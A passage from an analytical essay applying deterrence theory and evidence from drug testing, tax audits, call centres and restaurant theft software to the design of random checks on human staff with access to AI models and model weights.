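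Doubling the penalty would halve the number of checks but leave misuse at 2 per cent, because the employer would respond to the harsher penalty by checking less. If the employer instead commits in advance to checking 3 per cent of people whatever it finds, misuse is no longer worth the risk and, in the model, disappears. After several years of clean results, the programme may look like a waste of money even though it produced them.

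When checks are scarce, announcing where they will take place can deter more violations than keeping the locations secret. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asked whether a city should tell drivers where its police are. Suppose the city has Z miles of road and G officers, each watching one mile, and that drivers gain V from speeding on any given mile and are fined K if caught. If the locations are secret, the expected fine on each mile is KG/Z, and drivers speed everywhere when this is less than V. If the city announces the locations, drivers obey the law on those G miles, provided that K is greater than V, and speed on the rest. Announcing therefore deters more speeding when KG/Z < V < K.

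Suppose a developer has 100 engineers who each run a different internal tool, with the same $5,000 gain from misuse and $200,000 loss if caught as before. If the company can review only two of them and keeps its choice secret, each faces an expected loss of $4,000, so all 100 misuse their tools. Naming the two in advance would at least deter them. If the company can review three, secrecy raises the expected loss to $6,000, so all 100 refrain. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the published version (Lazear, 2006), concludes more generally that incentives should be concentrated where people find the desired behaviour most burdensome.

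The jump from two protected tools to 100 comes from assuming that everybody has the same gain and loss. In a real workforce, where these vary, the improvement would be gradual. The argument for announcing also assumes that each engineer is tied to one tool. If engineers can move to a tool that isn't on the list (displacement), announcing the list may protect nothing.

In Lazear's tax example, when auditors are few, announcing which items they will examine deters more cheating, but secrecy raises more money, because people cheat on everything and then pay fines on whatever the auditors examine. A developer that cares most about identifying untrustworthy staff might prefer secret checks for the same reason. It would remove more people but deter fewer, and it would have to tolerate their misuse until they were caught. That could be acceptable when staff are running side businesses, but hardly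 when they are stealing model weights.

Checks can also be concentrated in time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that irregular bursts of intense policing can be the best use of limited resources, and find support for their theory in Belgian police data on traffic. The logic resembles Lazear's. Suppose it takes a 10 per cent monthly risk of being caught to deter an engineer, but the company can only run enough checks to create an average risk of 4 per cent. Spreading the checks evenly deters nobody, while a known 10 per cent risk in two months out of five deters people for those two months. A developer might choose the weeks around the completion of a new model, when there is most to steal. However, this works best for misuse that has to happen at a particular time, because a thief who can wait will act when the risk is lower.

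### When a mixture is best

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) provides the most useful result for designing a programme. It models a regulator inspecting a firm whose quality rises and falls, depending partly on the firm's effort. An inspection reveals the current quality to everybody, and the firm cares about its reputation. Inspections therefore give the firm a reason to keep up its effort, and they also give the regulator information it wants.

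If incentives are the main concern, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. The firm must have enough incentive at all times, and under a fixed schedule its incentive is weakest just after an inspection. The regulator therefore has to make the interval short enough to provide sufficient incentive even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary later in the interval. A constant chance of inspection provides just enough incentive throughout.

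Their formulas can be used to estimate how many inspections a random schedule saves. The threat of an inspection is weaker the further away it is, both because people discount the future and because the effects of today's effort wear off. Suppose that together these weaken the threat at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, and that the firm needs it to stay at least half as strong as the threat of an immediate inspection. A fixed schedule then needs an inspection about every eight months, or 1.44 a year. A random schedule needs an average of one a year, around 30 per cent fewer, to get the same effort from staff.

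If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because a random inspection may come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. If the regulator also wants to influence how firms behave, the best policy can be a mixture of fixed and random inspections. A recently inspected firm is exempt for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms and moves the others into a pool where inspections are random.

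Varas and colleagues had schools, restaurants and aircraft in mind, but their model also suits the rescreening of AI staff, which looks at a person's present state (such as debts and outside ties) and gives the company information it wants for its own sake. The model fits log reviews less well because they examine past acts. If the company keeps complete logs for two years, a review on a known date will cover everything since the last one, so surprise adds little unless people can remove evidence beforehand. A programme might therefore rescreen people on fixed dates and schedule log reviews at random. It should be wary of the inspection-free holiday, though. A firm whose quality slips during the holiday may still be in poor shape when the inspector arrives, but if an engineer's misuse leaves a trace for only three days, a later review will not find it.

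Checks on fixed dates may also be useful for encouraging staff to report their own lapses. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an agent who is supposed to comply and to disclose any lapse. It finds that regular inspections, suspended while the agent has a declared lapse, secure the most compliance. This could work for problems the company would rather hear about than punish, such as undeclared second jobs or files left on the wrong laptop. It is of little use against someone who intends to conceal what they are doing.

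*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) lets the employer design the monitoring technology itself and finds that the best scheme for sustaining effort produces rare but informative bad news at random times, each instance followed by immediate dismissal. Over time, the bad news becomes more precise but less frequent, and the worker becomes more entrenched. An AI developer should hesitate to check long-serving staff less often on this basis, because long service is a poor reason for fewer checks if most known insiders became threats only after joining, as Martin and Mercer report.

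### Whether people relax after a check

All of these models assume that people judge the risk correctly, but tax research suggests that they often don't. In laboratory tax games, participants earn money, decide how much to declare and face a known chance of an audit in each round. They often declare less in the round after an audit, even though the chance of another is the same. The economist Luigi Mittone and others call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice. Some participants may also be trying to win back what the audit cost them.

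Real taxpayers seem to behave differently. Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw studied a British programme that picks tax returns for audit at random, so the people it didn't pick are a fair comparison group. Those audited reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, though the effect gradually faded. The increase came only from people whose returns had contained errors. The researchers think reporting rose because an audit gives the tax office information about a person's income, which makes later underreporting harder to hide.

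The field result deserves more weight for long-run behaviour because it involves real incomes and covers years instead of minutes. But annual tax returns can't show whether people relax for two weeks after a check, which is long enough to copy a file. The lasting effect could also be weaker at an AI developer, because if an engineer's work changes every few months, the company learns little from a log review about the engineer's conduct next year. The simplest precaution is to make some second checks soon after the first and tell staff that this happens.

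### The call-centre experiment

The best test of the theory in an ordinary workplace comes from telephone fundraising. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) worked with a company whose callers earned more when more people agreed to donate. Callers could therefore increase their pay by recording a refusal as a pledge. To discourage this, the company rang back a sample of the supposed donors and told callers and their supervisors about any false pledges it found.

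The experiment varied how much of this cheating the company appeared to notice. The company kept calling donors and recording the results, but at some times and places it passed on only some of the bad results. Monitoring therefore seemed laxer to the callers, while the researchers could still see how many pledges were false. Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment. This design avoids the usual problem that a company that checks less also finds less, and so can't tell whether behaviour has changed.

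A significant fraction of employees made more false claims when the apparent risk of being caught fell. Nagin and colleagues call them "rational cheaters". A substantial proportion didn't respond at all. Employees who thought the company treated them unfairly and didn't care about them tended to respond the most.

The experiment is good evidence that changing people's perceived chance of being caught can change their behaviour while they stay in the same jobs. Neither selection nor removal can easily explain the result. The experiment also gives a reason not to apply a single deterrence figure to a whole workforce. If 30 engineers out of 100 respond to checks, the other 70 might be honest whatever the company does, in which case checking them achieves nothing but costs little. Or a few of the 70 might be dishonest whatever the company does, in which case the checks won't deter them and will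 have to catch them. The average fall in misuse would be the same in both cases.

How far this applies to AI developers depends on the kind of misuse. Much like making a false pledge, running private jobs on an unreleased model is a small, profitable offence that one person commits many times. The experiment is much weaker evidence about stealing weights. The callers also did routine work that a phone call could verify, whereas an expert might need several days to judge whether a safety researcher's dangerous request to a model was legitimate. Most engineers at a leading developer have far more to lose by dismissal than a telephone fundraiser, which should make them easier to deter, at least while they want to keep the job.

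### Whether monitoring weakens loyalty

If honest behaviour depends partly on how people feel about their employer, checks could do harm by worsening those feelings. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested a version of this idea in the laboratory. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received double the amount given. The principal first chose whether to require a small minimum transfer or leave the amount entirely up to the agent.

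Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, they gave an average of about 17.5, compared with 23 when they were free to give nothing. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. But the harm depended on how high the minimum was. A minimum of 20 points left the principal better off than setting no minimum, because it raised selfish agents' contributions by more than it reduced those of generous agents. These results suggest that the worst policy is a token check, because it offends people without catching anyone.

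The size of the effect is in doubt. A later paper with almost the same title, *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), reports three repetitions of the low and medium treatments with 364 students. The results largely conflict with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. In other versions of the game, the hidden cost disappears when the minimum applies to both parties instead of only the agent.

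A 2008 laboratory experiment by the economists David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval was closer to a real job. People worked at a task while a principal chose how closely to monitor them. Most worked harder when monitored, as Becker's model would predict. There was some sign that monitoring above a certain level weakened workers' own motivation, and a personal link between worker and principal was important to this effect. Monitoring can therefore both increase effort and weaken motivation in the same workplace, and the balance depends on how intense it is and who seems to be doing it.

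None of these experiments measures misuse. Giving another student fewer points is ungenerous, and an engineer who stops volunteering for weekend work after a desk search hasn't stolen anything. Colleagues are often the first to notice when somebody is in trouble, so the more serious risk to security is that people who resent the security team may stop telling it what they see. A count of failed checks would not show that these reports were missing.

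The experiments suggest that checks should have a real chance of finding something, and that they should apply to executives as well as engineers, because people responded much better to a rule that bound both sides. Choosing people by lottery may also help, because a random draw is hard to see as an accusation. But the evidence is too thin, and the effects in the repeat experiments too small, to justify leaving access to model weights unchecked to preserve goodwill.

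### Which insiders the model fits

Opportunists fit Becker's model best, partly because they usually have to repeat the misuse to make it worthwhile, which gives repeated checks more chances to catch them. A believable 10 per cent annual risk of dismissal could well be enough to deter someone from reading an acquaintance's conversations or selling time on a model.

The threat of being caught can deter aggrieved employees at first, but it becomes less effective over time. People refrain from misuse when the gain is smaller than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. If the gain is larger than the loss, even certain discovery will not deter them. This may be true of people who are already leaving, unless they face a real prospect of prosecution or a damaged reputation. It is true of some ideologues from the start, because publicity can be part of the gain for them.

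The deterrence model fits state agents badly. A government may pay them well, promise to get them out of the country or threaten their relatives. A threat effectively adds to the gain from misuse, since refusing would bring harm, and an employer can't match it with the prospect of dismissal. Training can also reduce the chance that a check reveals anything. Checks might still deter the agency that runs the agents. If it has spent years placing somebody inside a developer, frequent checks could persuade it to wait or to use the agent more sparingly. That would be of some benefit, but the developer couldn't observe it.

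Periodic checks are even less suited to stopping people who plan one irreversible act, whoever they work for. The 41 per cent in the earlier example depended on five years of continuing misuse, but someone stealing the weights needs to copy them only once. Discovery afterwards may lead to an arrest, but it won't recover a file that has been copied to another country. A check can prevent the loss only if it happens during the preparations. If those take a month and checks happen at random about once a year, the chance of a check in time is 8 per cent. If such a check detects the preparations one time in five, the chance of stopping the theft is under 2 per cent. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights doesn't depend on when a check happens or whether the thief fears one.

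## What studies of drug testing found

Drug testing has produced more research on random checks than any other practice. It spread through American workplaces in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s, 46 per cent of workers in private firms said their employer tested for drugs (Carpenter, 2007, *Workplace Drug Testing and Worker Drug Use*). The law requires testing in some industries. US airlines, for example, must test a random sample of staff in safety-related jobs and report the results, so researchers have many years of data.

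There are many studies of drug testing, but most are weak. Carpenter quotes an expert panel that concluded in 1994 that nobody had adequately shown that testing prevents drug use. Better studies have appeared since, but the randomised trials took place in schools. The evidence on workplaces still comes mostly from surveys and from comparisons of records before and after a rule changed.

### Drug use, positive tests and accidents

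These studies measure self-reported drug use, positive tests or accidents. A testing programme can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others, and employers usually most want to prevent accidents.

Suppose 60 workers in a firm of 1,000 use marijuana regularly, and the firm announces the date it will test everybody. If 30 of the 60 stop for long enough to pass and then start again, the firm will find half as many users as it would have in a surprise test, although just as many people use the drug over the year. Asking people directly avoids this problem, but workers who could lose their jobs over drugs have a good reason to lie.

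Accidents are harder to hide, but most have nothing to do with drugs. If a firm has 200 accidents a year and drug use causes ten of them, halving drug use would prevent five. Chance alone would typically move the annual total by about 14 in either direction (the square root of 200), so even a very successful programme would probably not show up in the accident figures. A fall in accidents can also have other causes, such as better vehicles or training.

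### Trials in schools

American schools can require random drug tests of pupils who take part in sports and other competitive activities, and two groups of researchers have used this to run randomised trials. *Outcomes of a Prospective Trial of Student-Athlete Drug Testing* (Goldberg, Elliot and colleagues, 2007) reports on the first trial, SATURN, which followed athletes at Oregon high schools for two years. All the schools agreed to introduce testing, and statisticians randomly chose which would start immediately and which would wait until the study was over.

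At the schools that started testing immediately, the researchers planned 15 visits a year on unpredictable days, with enough tests over the year for about half the athletes. Athletes who had already been tested could be drawn again, so each athlete had roughly a 40 per cent chance of being tested at least once in a year. Those who tested positive had to attend counselling, but they stayed on the team unless they refused, and the result didn't go on their permanent record.

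The athletes completed confidential questionnaires at the start and at four follow-ups. Past-month drug use did not differ significantly between the two groups at any follow-up. Past-year drug use was lower at the testing schools at two follow-ups, and so was a combined measure of drug and alcohol use. Four of the 16 comparisons therefore favoured testing, and those four overlap because both measures include drugs. Goldberg and colleagues point out that deterrence should have shown up most clearly in the past-month figures, since the past year included summer months when nobody faced a test.

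Some attitudes also worsened. By the end, athletes at the testing schools believed less strongly than those at the other schools that testing was a reason not to use drugs. They were also less convinced that people in authority opposed drug use, scoring 5.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.9. The researchers suggest that the lenient penalties may have limited deterrence. Those penalties could perhaps explain this result too.

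SATURN lost much of the advantage of random assignment. Only 11 of the 18 schools that joined stayed in the analysis. The researchers removed five schools in one district for breaking the study's rules and two others that cut back their testing after a legal challenge. Only about a third of the original athletes answered the final survey, partly because many had graduated. The groups lost athletes at similar rates, but those who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other.

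The second trial was much larger. James-Burdumy, Goesling and colleagues (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Mandatory-Random Student Drug Testing*, studied more than 4,700 pupils at 36 high schools for the US Department of Education. About half the schools, chosen at random, began testing in the 2007–08 school year, and the rest waited a year. After a year, 16 per cent of pupils subject to testing said they had used a substance covered by their district's tests in the past 30 days, against 22 per cent of comparable pupils at the schools still waiting.

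The programme was also supposed to influence pupils who weren't subject to testing, through their friends, but there was no sign that it did. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Impact Evaluation of Mandatory Random Student Drug Testing*, 36 per cent of these pupils reported recent substance use in both groups of schools. Testing also didn't change what pupils expected to do later. Among those subject to testing, 34 per cent said they would definitely or probably use substances in the next year, compared with 33 per cent at the other schools. Some pupils may therefore have put off drug use while they could be tested, without losing interest in it.

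Another possibility is that testing made pupils less honest on the questionnaire. Their answers about future use are weak evidence against this, because pupils who hid their recent drug use might also have hidden their plans to use drugs. But admitting to a plan is less risky than admitting to something a test could confirm. The researchers found no evidence that testing reduced participation in activities, so the result probably isn't due to drug users leaving their teams.

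*Drug testing in schools* (2017), a review by the EU's drugs agency, EMCDDA, found seven eligible papers, all American, and concluded that testing had little or no effect. According to the review, the 36-school trial also recorded lower use on five other measures, but none of these differences was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The trial's districts had volunteered for testing and were mostly in southern states, so the effect might differ elsewhere.

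The two trials conflict less than they seem to, because SATURN was small enough to miss a moderate effect. At its last survey, the average score for past-month drug use, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 0.165 at the testing schools and 0.261 at the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and the scores were almost identical at the other three follow-ups. The larger trial deserves more weight, and it suggests that random testing moderately reduces recent drug use among the pupils subject to it, at least for a year.

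A pilot for SATURN compared one school that tested its athletes with one that didn't, and found less past-month drug use at the testing school. The full trial did not replicate this result. With only one school in each group, any other difference between the schools could have caused the pilot's result. An AI developer that introduced log reviews in one team and compared it with one other team would have the same problem.

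### Workplace records before and after testing

Two reviews of workplace drug testing found no randomised trials. The first, published in 2014, covered 23 studies and rated only one as methodologically strong. That study found that random alcohol testing reduced fatal accidents in the transport industry. Duraisingam, McEntee and colleagues (2023), in *Alcohol and Other Drug Use*, updated the review with seven newer studies and rated six of them as weak.

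For the Cochrane review *Does random drug and alcohol testing prevent injuries in workers?*, researchers searched for studies up to November 2020 and screened 4,198 results. Cochrane reviews health research to strict standards, and only one study qualified. It covered 511,745 random alcohol tests of US airline staff between 1995 and 2002 but had no data on injuries.

The airlines tested 25 per cent of the relevant staff each year until 1997 and 10 per cent from 1998. After the reduction, the average positivity rate rose by an estimated 0.04 percentage points, from 0.07 to 0.11 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) was 0.005 to 0.075 percentage points. An increase would be expected if testing deters people from drinking before work. But the change affected all the airlines at once, so there was no comparison group, and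 Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

An airline that counted only the people it caught would have seen a fall, even though the positivity rate rose. For every 100,000 staff, testing 25 per cent a year would find about 18 people, while testing 10 per cent would find 11. Airlines caught and removed fewer drinkers after 1998, which could explain part of the rise in the positivity rate, but the difference is only about seven people a year. The positivity rates imply that about 40 more people in every 100,000 would have failed a test at any given time, so the drop in removals alone probably can't explain a rapid increase.

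In an earlier Cochrane review, *Alcohol and drug screening of occupational drivers for preventing injury*, Cashman, Ruotsalainen and colleagues (2009) found two usable studies, both interrupted time series. In this design, researchers estimate the trend before a rule begins, then check whether the figures jump or the trend changes afterwards. One study followed injuries among 115,019 employees of five large US transport companies from 1983 to 1999, and the other used federal data on interstate truck drivers.

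| Testing and data | Immediate change (95% interval) | Change in the yearly trend (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol testing, five companies | −1.25 injuries per 100 person-years (−2.29 to −0.21) | −0.28 (−0.78 to 0.21) |
| Random drug testing, five companies | +1.26 injuries per 100 person-years (0.36 to 2.16) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.07) |
| Random drug testing, truck drivers | −1.36 injuries per 100 person-years (−1.69 to 0.41) | −0.83 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles (−1.08 to −0.58) |

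Alcohol testing, which included tests on suspicion as well as random ones, came with an immediate fall in injuries but no clear change in the long-term trend. Random drug testing came with a faster long-term decline in both studies. (The interval for the immediate change among truck drivers is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint.)

At the five companies, however, injuries rose when random drug testing began. At the estimated rates, the faster decline would have taken six to seven years to cancel out that rise. Drug tests seem unlikely to suddenly cause injuries, so something else probably changed at the same time. If so, the improvements could also have had another cause. Cashman and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against testing drivers as a solution by itself.

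A Japanese study shows the value of a comparison group. Since May 2011, employers have had to breath-test commercial truck drivers at the start and end of their shifts. During the study period, the law didn't require this for drivers who carried only their own company's goods. Ichikawa, Inada and colleagues (2023), in *Trend in Alcohol-related Crashes*, compared the two groups using police data on about 1.8 million crashes between 1995 and 2020.

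Ichikawa and colleagues found no evident effect of the breath tests introduced for commercial drivers in Japan in 2011. The share of these drivers' crashes that involved alcohol fell by 13.5 per cent a year from 2001 to 2012. It fell just as fast among other drivers (14.9 per cent a year until 2011), most likely because Japan had toughened its drink-driving laws. The decline then stopped in both groups. Comparing only commercial drivers' crashes just before and after 2011 could have made the tests appear effective.

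Drivers knew exactly when these tests would happen and could drink in between, and those who started or finished away from the office reported by phone. The researchers also suspect that the tougher laws had already deterred everyone who could easily be deterred, leaving a few persistent drink-drivers. The study therefore gives reason to doubt predictable checks, but it is weak evidence against unpredictable ones.

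The most favourable recent result comes from a study of a Portuguese railway company, the only study that Duraisingam and colleagues rated as moderate rather than weak. Over five and a half years, employees who had not had a random test were 3.7 times as likely to have an accident as those who had. Among white-collar staff, the odds were 7.8 times as high. The larger figure for white-collar staff is suspicious, since drink and drugs should affect office workers' safety less than train drivers'. One possible explanation is that some employees went untested because they were at home recovering from an accident.

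Accident figures can also fall because people stop reporting accidents. One of the weaker American studies in the same review found that companies with drug-testing policies had fewer injuries that required no time off work, but no fewer of the more serious injuries. Testing may have prevented only minor injuries, but workers may also have stopped reporting them if a report could lead to a drug test. AI developers would probably receive fewer reports of security lapses if they investigated everybody who reported one.

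### Whether testing deters drug use among workers

The best evidence on drug use among adults at work comes from the military. In 1981 the US armed forces introduced a "zero tolerance" drug policy that included testing. In a 1999 paper that Carpenter describes, the economists Stephen Mehay and Rosalie Pacula compared drug use among military personnel and civilians in surveys from before and after the change. This let them subtract the existing difference between the two groups and the general decline in drug use.

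In an invented example, drug use falls from 25 to 5 per cent in the military and from 20 to 12 per cent among civilians. Because civilian use fell by eight points, eight of the military's 20 points might have happened anyway, so the policy's estimated effect would be 12 points. In the real data, military personnel reported much lower drug use than civilians in 1995, even after the adjustment for the earlier difference.

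The design is better than a single survey, but it measures the effect of the whole policy. The armed forces could remove people who failed a test, and some drug users may not have enlisted. Military personnel also had strong reasons to conceal drug use. But many civilian employers introduced testing during the same years, which would make the military policy look less effective than it was. The paper makes it plausible that strict testing with severe penalties reduces drug use in an organisation, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to deterrence.

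Carpenter analysed surveys of 57,397 adults working in private firms between 2000 and 2002. About 5 per cent of those whose employers tested for drugs had used marijuana in the past month, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. After adjusting for differences in the workers, their jobs and their industries, Carpenter found that the odds of marijuana use were 37 per cent lower at firms that tested.

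Earlier researchers had attributed differences like this to testing, but firms that test also tend to take other measures against drugs. Carpenter found that 94 per cent of workers at testing firms reported a written drug policy, compared with 53 per cent elsewhere, and 56 per cent reported drug education, compared with 21 per cent. Adjusting for these measures and for employee assistance programmes moved the odds ratio for marijuana use from 0.63 to 0.70. If 80 in every 1,000 workers would use marijuana without testing, an odds ratio of 0.63 implies about 52 users with testing, and 0.70 implies about 57. Earlier estimates of testing's effect therefore seem to have been slightly too high, though most of the difference remained after the adjustment.

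Carpenter then asked whether marijuana use was lowest where the risk and the penalty were greatest, as deterrence would predict.

| What workers said about their employer | Odds of marijuana use, compared with firms that don't test |
|---|---|
| Tests at hiring only | 0.72 |
| Tests at random only | 0.72 |
| Tests both at hiring and at random | 0.44 |
| Fires people for a first positive test | 0.56 |
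| Refers them to treatment or counselling | 0.71 |
| Has no official penalty | 0.80 |

The odds of drug use were lowest at firms that tested at both stages and at firms that dismissed people for a first offence. The relationship between test frequency and drug use held when Carpenter left out workers who would be fired for a positive test, who had the most reason to lie in the survey.

But deterrence doesn't easily explain the figure for testing only at hiring. A worker who has already passed that test has little reason to fear it, yet the odds at these firms were as low as at firms that only tested at random. Drug users may avoid applying to firms that test, or such firms may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. Either could also explain some of the apparent effect of random testing. Carpenter acknowledges that this kind of survey can't prove that testing reduces drug use,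 but considers deterrence the most likely explanation overall.

Later studies haven't settled the question. An Australian survey covered by Duraisingam and colleagues found lower odds of drug use where employers combined testing with education, a written policy and help for staff. Testing alone, or with only a written policy, was not associated with drug use. In an Italian study of transport workers, positive drug tests fell over four years, but the workers knew the dates well in advance, so they may simply have learned when to stop using drugs before a test.

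Morse, Askovic and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions*, excluded one-off surveys and found little evidence in favour of testing. Only two of the original studies they found had followed a workplace over time. In one, increasing random drug testing at a factory made no significant difference to risky drinking, but this result does not directly test the effect on drug use. The other followed Spanish construction workers through a programme of testing, education and counselling. Risky drinking fell from 14.6 to 10.6 per cent in the first year, but any part of the programme could have caused the fall.

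The two recent reviews disagree about whether drug use rose or fell in the Spanish study. Morse and colleagues report a small but significant increase between the first and second years, from 6.7 to 6.9 per cent, while Duraisingam and colleagues report a significant decline. A change that small has little practical importance in either direction.

### From drug use to misuse of access

Private misuse of an AI system, such as running a side business on an unreleased model, resembles drug use in that people usually do it repeatedly and for personal benefit. If the result of the 36-school trial carries over, random log reviews might reduce such misuse by around a quarter among people who know they face checks. This is a rough guess based on teenagers, and it could easily be too low, because an engineer can give up a side business fairly easily, while some drug users are dependent and find it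 hard to stop.

The school trial also gives developers no reason to expect much improvement among staff who aren't checked. For example, if a company reviews its engineers' logs but not its contractors' logs, the contractors may not behave any better.

The comparison is weaker for detection, because a drug leaves a trace in the body whether or not anyone planned to record it, while some insiders can change what a computer system records. A positive drug test is also fairly easy to verify. In SATURN, the laboratory confirmed positive results with a second, more precise method, and pupils could ask for a separate sample to be analysed. There is no similar second test to establish from a log whether someone's request to a model was legitimate.

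The main difference between serious misuse and drug use is that serious misuse is rare and may happen only once. About 6 per cent of the workers in Carpenter's survey had used marijuana in the past month, so a change of a quarter in that share was large enough to measure. Drinking among airline staff was much rarer, but the researchers could detect a change of four in 10,000 because they had half a million tests. No AI developer has enough staff to measure changes in the theft of model weights this way.

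Total security incidents would be a poor measure of misuse, just as accidents are a poor measure of drug use. Most lost laptops and misdirected files probably result from carelessness, so the total could stay the same even if checks had deterred a thief. Drug studies also mostly count people who used drugs in the past month or year, so they can't show whether random checks would deter a one-time theft.

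## How changes in who is tested can look like deterrence

Firms that test for drugs may have fewer drug users partly because drug users avoid applying to them, and there were hints of this in Carpenter's survey. Who works at a company can also change when it starts checking its existing staff, which can make the checks look much more effective than they are.

### How the group changes

Suppose an AI developer announces random log reviews for everyone with access to an unreleased model. Some people who hoped to exploit the model may decide not to apply for a job there. An engineer who uses it to run a side business may resign or ask to transfer to a team whose logs nobody reviews. The developer may dismiss the people it catches. It may also change who is subject to review, such as by adding office staff or dropping contractors.

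All of these changes can lower the positivity rate, but they don't all reduce misuse. Resignations and dismissals reduce it at that company. A transfer may only move the misuse to another team, and adding office staff to the lottery doesn't affect it. Quest Diagnostics, which sells drug tests, has suggested that expecting a test may put people off both using drugs and applying for jobs that require testing. You can't tell from a count of positive tests how much of a decline came from deterrence and how much from a change in who applied.

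The group can also change for the worse. If honest engineers with good offers elsewhere resent the reviews and leave, the positivity rate will rise even though nobody is behaving worse.

### A fall of 39 per cent with no change in behaviour

At a hypothetical company, 1,000 people have access to a model, and a yearly review always detects misuse. 950 of them each have a 1 per cent chance of misusing their access in a year, and the other 50 each have a 20 per cent chance. The company can expect to find 9.5 offenders among the 950 and ten among the 50, a positivity rate of 1.95 per cent.

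If 40 of the 50 high-risk people leave and the company replaces them with low-risk staff, it can expect 9.9 offenders among 990 low-risk people and two among the ten remaining high-risk people. The positivity rate falls by 39 per cent, to 1.19 per cent, although each person is as likely to misuse access as before. The effect is large because the high-risk group made up only 5 per cent of the staff but was responsible for about half of the misuse.

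Dismissals alone would work much more slowly in this example. If the company fired everybody it caught and hired low-risk replacements, it would lose about a fifth of its remaining high-risk staff each year. Going from 50 to 10 would take about seven years.

For a team that stays the same size, the change in the positivity rate can be split into two parts:

change = s × (after − before) + (1 − s) × (joiners − leavers)

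Here s is the share of the team that stays, and "before" and "after" are the positivity rates of those people in the two periods. This part of the formula measures change within individuals. The rest measures the effect of changes in composition by comparing the people who joined with the people they replaced. In the example, 96 per cent of the team stayed and behaved as before, so the within-person part is zero. The composition part is 0.04 × (1 − 20), or −0.76 percentage points, which accounts for the entire fall.

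Both can happen at once. If the 960 people who stayed had also halved their misuse, the positivity rate would have dropped to about 0.62 per cent. The company could then have announced a fall of 68 per cent, but less than half of it would have come from changed behaviour.

Even if the same people are caught less often, the checks haven't necessarily deterred them, because they may have become better at hiding misuse. Following only people who were caught is also misleading. Someone with a constant 20 per cent chance of misuse each year who is caught this year has an 80 per cent chance of not misusing the system next year. A company that tracked only its known offenders would therefore see a large improvement even if its checks had no effect.

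### Theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a study of American restaurants, separated changed behaviour from staff turnover. It analysed the effects of software that detects theft by waiters and bartenders. In the most common trick, a waiter takes a drink that one customer has already paid for, moves it on the computer to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, and pockets the price of the drink. The software gave managers a weekly report naming the staff involved. It flagged only blatant cases, worth an average of $108 a week per restaurant, so the real losses were probably much larger.

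The data covered 392 restaurants in five chains between March 2010 and February 2012. The vendor installed the software on its own team's schedule, apparently without regard to where theft was worst, so restaurants still waiting for it could serve as a comparison group. The vendor also ran the software on older sales records, so the researchers could measure theft from before managers received any reports. A company that has just started monitoring usually can't do this.

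Theft that the software can detect fell by 22 per cent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The estimated fall was $7 in the first month, which could have been chance, but $48 by the third. Revenue rose by about 7 per cent. Waiters who were making less from theft may have worked harder for tips, though some of the increase could have come from a fall in theft that the software didn't detect.

Pierce and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways to test whether turnover explained the fall in theft. Theft fell by 5.3 cents per hour worked when they compared each restaurant with itself over time, regardless of who worked there, and by 5.6 cents when they compared each worker with the same worker over time. If the software had worked mainly by replacing thieves with honest staff, the fall would have been much larger in the restaurant comparison. Turnover therefore explains almost none of the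 fall. The 2015 version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the results primarily to changed behaviour.

After the software arrived, however, staff with a record of flagged theft were about 14 per cent more likely than before to leave in any given week, while other staff were about 17 per cent less likely to. Most of the thieves who left probably quit rather than being fired. Departures didn't increase in the two weeks after managers received a report, and most of the managers interviewed were reluctant to fire people because training replacements was expensive.

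Turnover explained little, even though thieves left faster, because only about 2 per cent of known thieves left each week. A 14 per cent increase in that rate means roughly three extra departures per 100 thieves over three months. Those departures could add up over several years. The study is strong evidence that monitoring changed behaviour in the first few months, but weaker evidence about what keeps theft low in the long run.

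Like the call-centre experiment, the study is a better guide to small, repeated misuse of an AI system than to the theft of model weights. Selection may also work differently at an AI developer. A waiter can easily find similar work elsewhere, but an engineer with valuable shares in the company is more likely to give up a side business than a job.

### Tests at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have decades of data on people with privileged access, here meaning permission to enter sensitive parts of a plant without an escort. Employees and contractors take a drug and alcohol test before they get access and then face random tests. The number of random tests each year equals half the workforce. These tests measure fitness for work, so a low positivity rate doesn't show that a plant has few potential thieves or saboteurs.

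The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2015* (2017) is the latest annual summary on the regulator's list of *Performance Reports*. It reports a positivity rate of 0.91 per cent in 88,611 pre-access tests and 0.36 per cent in 64,760 random tests. Both rates include people who refused a test or tried to cheat.

| Share of tests positive, 2015 | Pre-access | Random |
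|---|---|---|
| Plant employees | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Contractors | 0.97% | 0.65% |
| Everybody | 0.91% | 0.36% |

The rate of drug and alcohol misuse was 60 per cent lower in random tests than in pre-access tests, but the threat of random tests cannot explain the whole gap, because nearly half of it comes from a difference in who was tested. The rates in the table imply that contractors took about 89 per cent of the pre-access tests and only 42 per cent of the random ones. The share due to this difference was calculated by splitting the gap by group, as the formula above does by individual.

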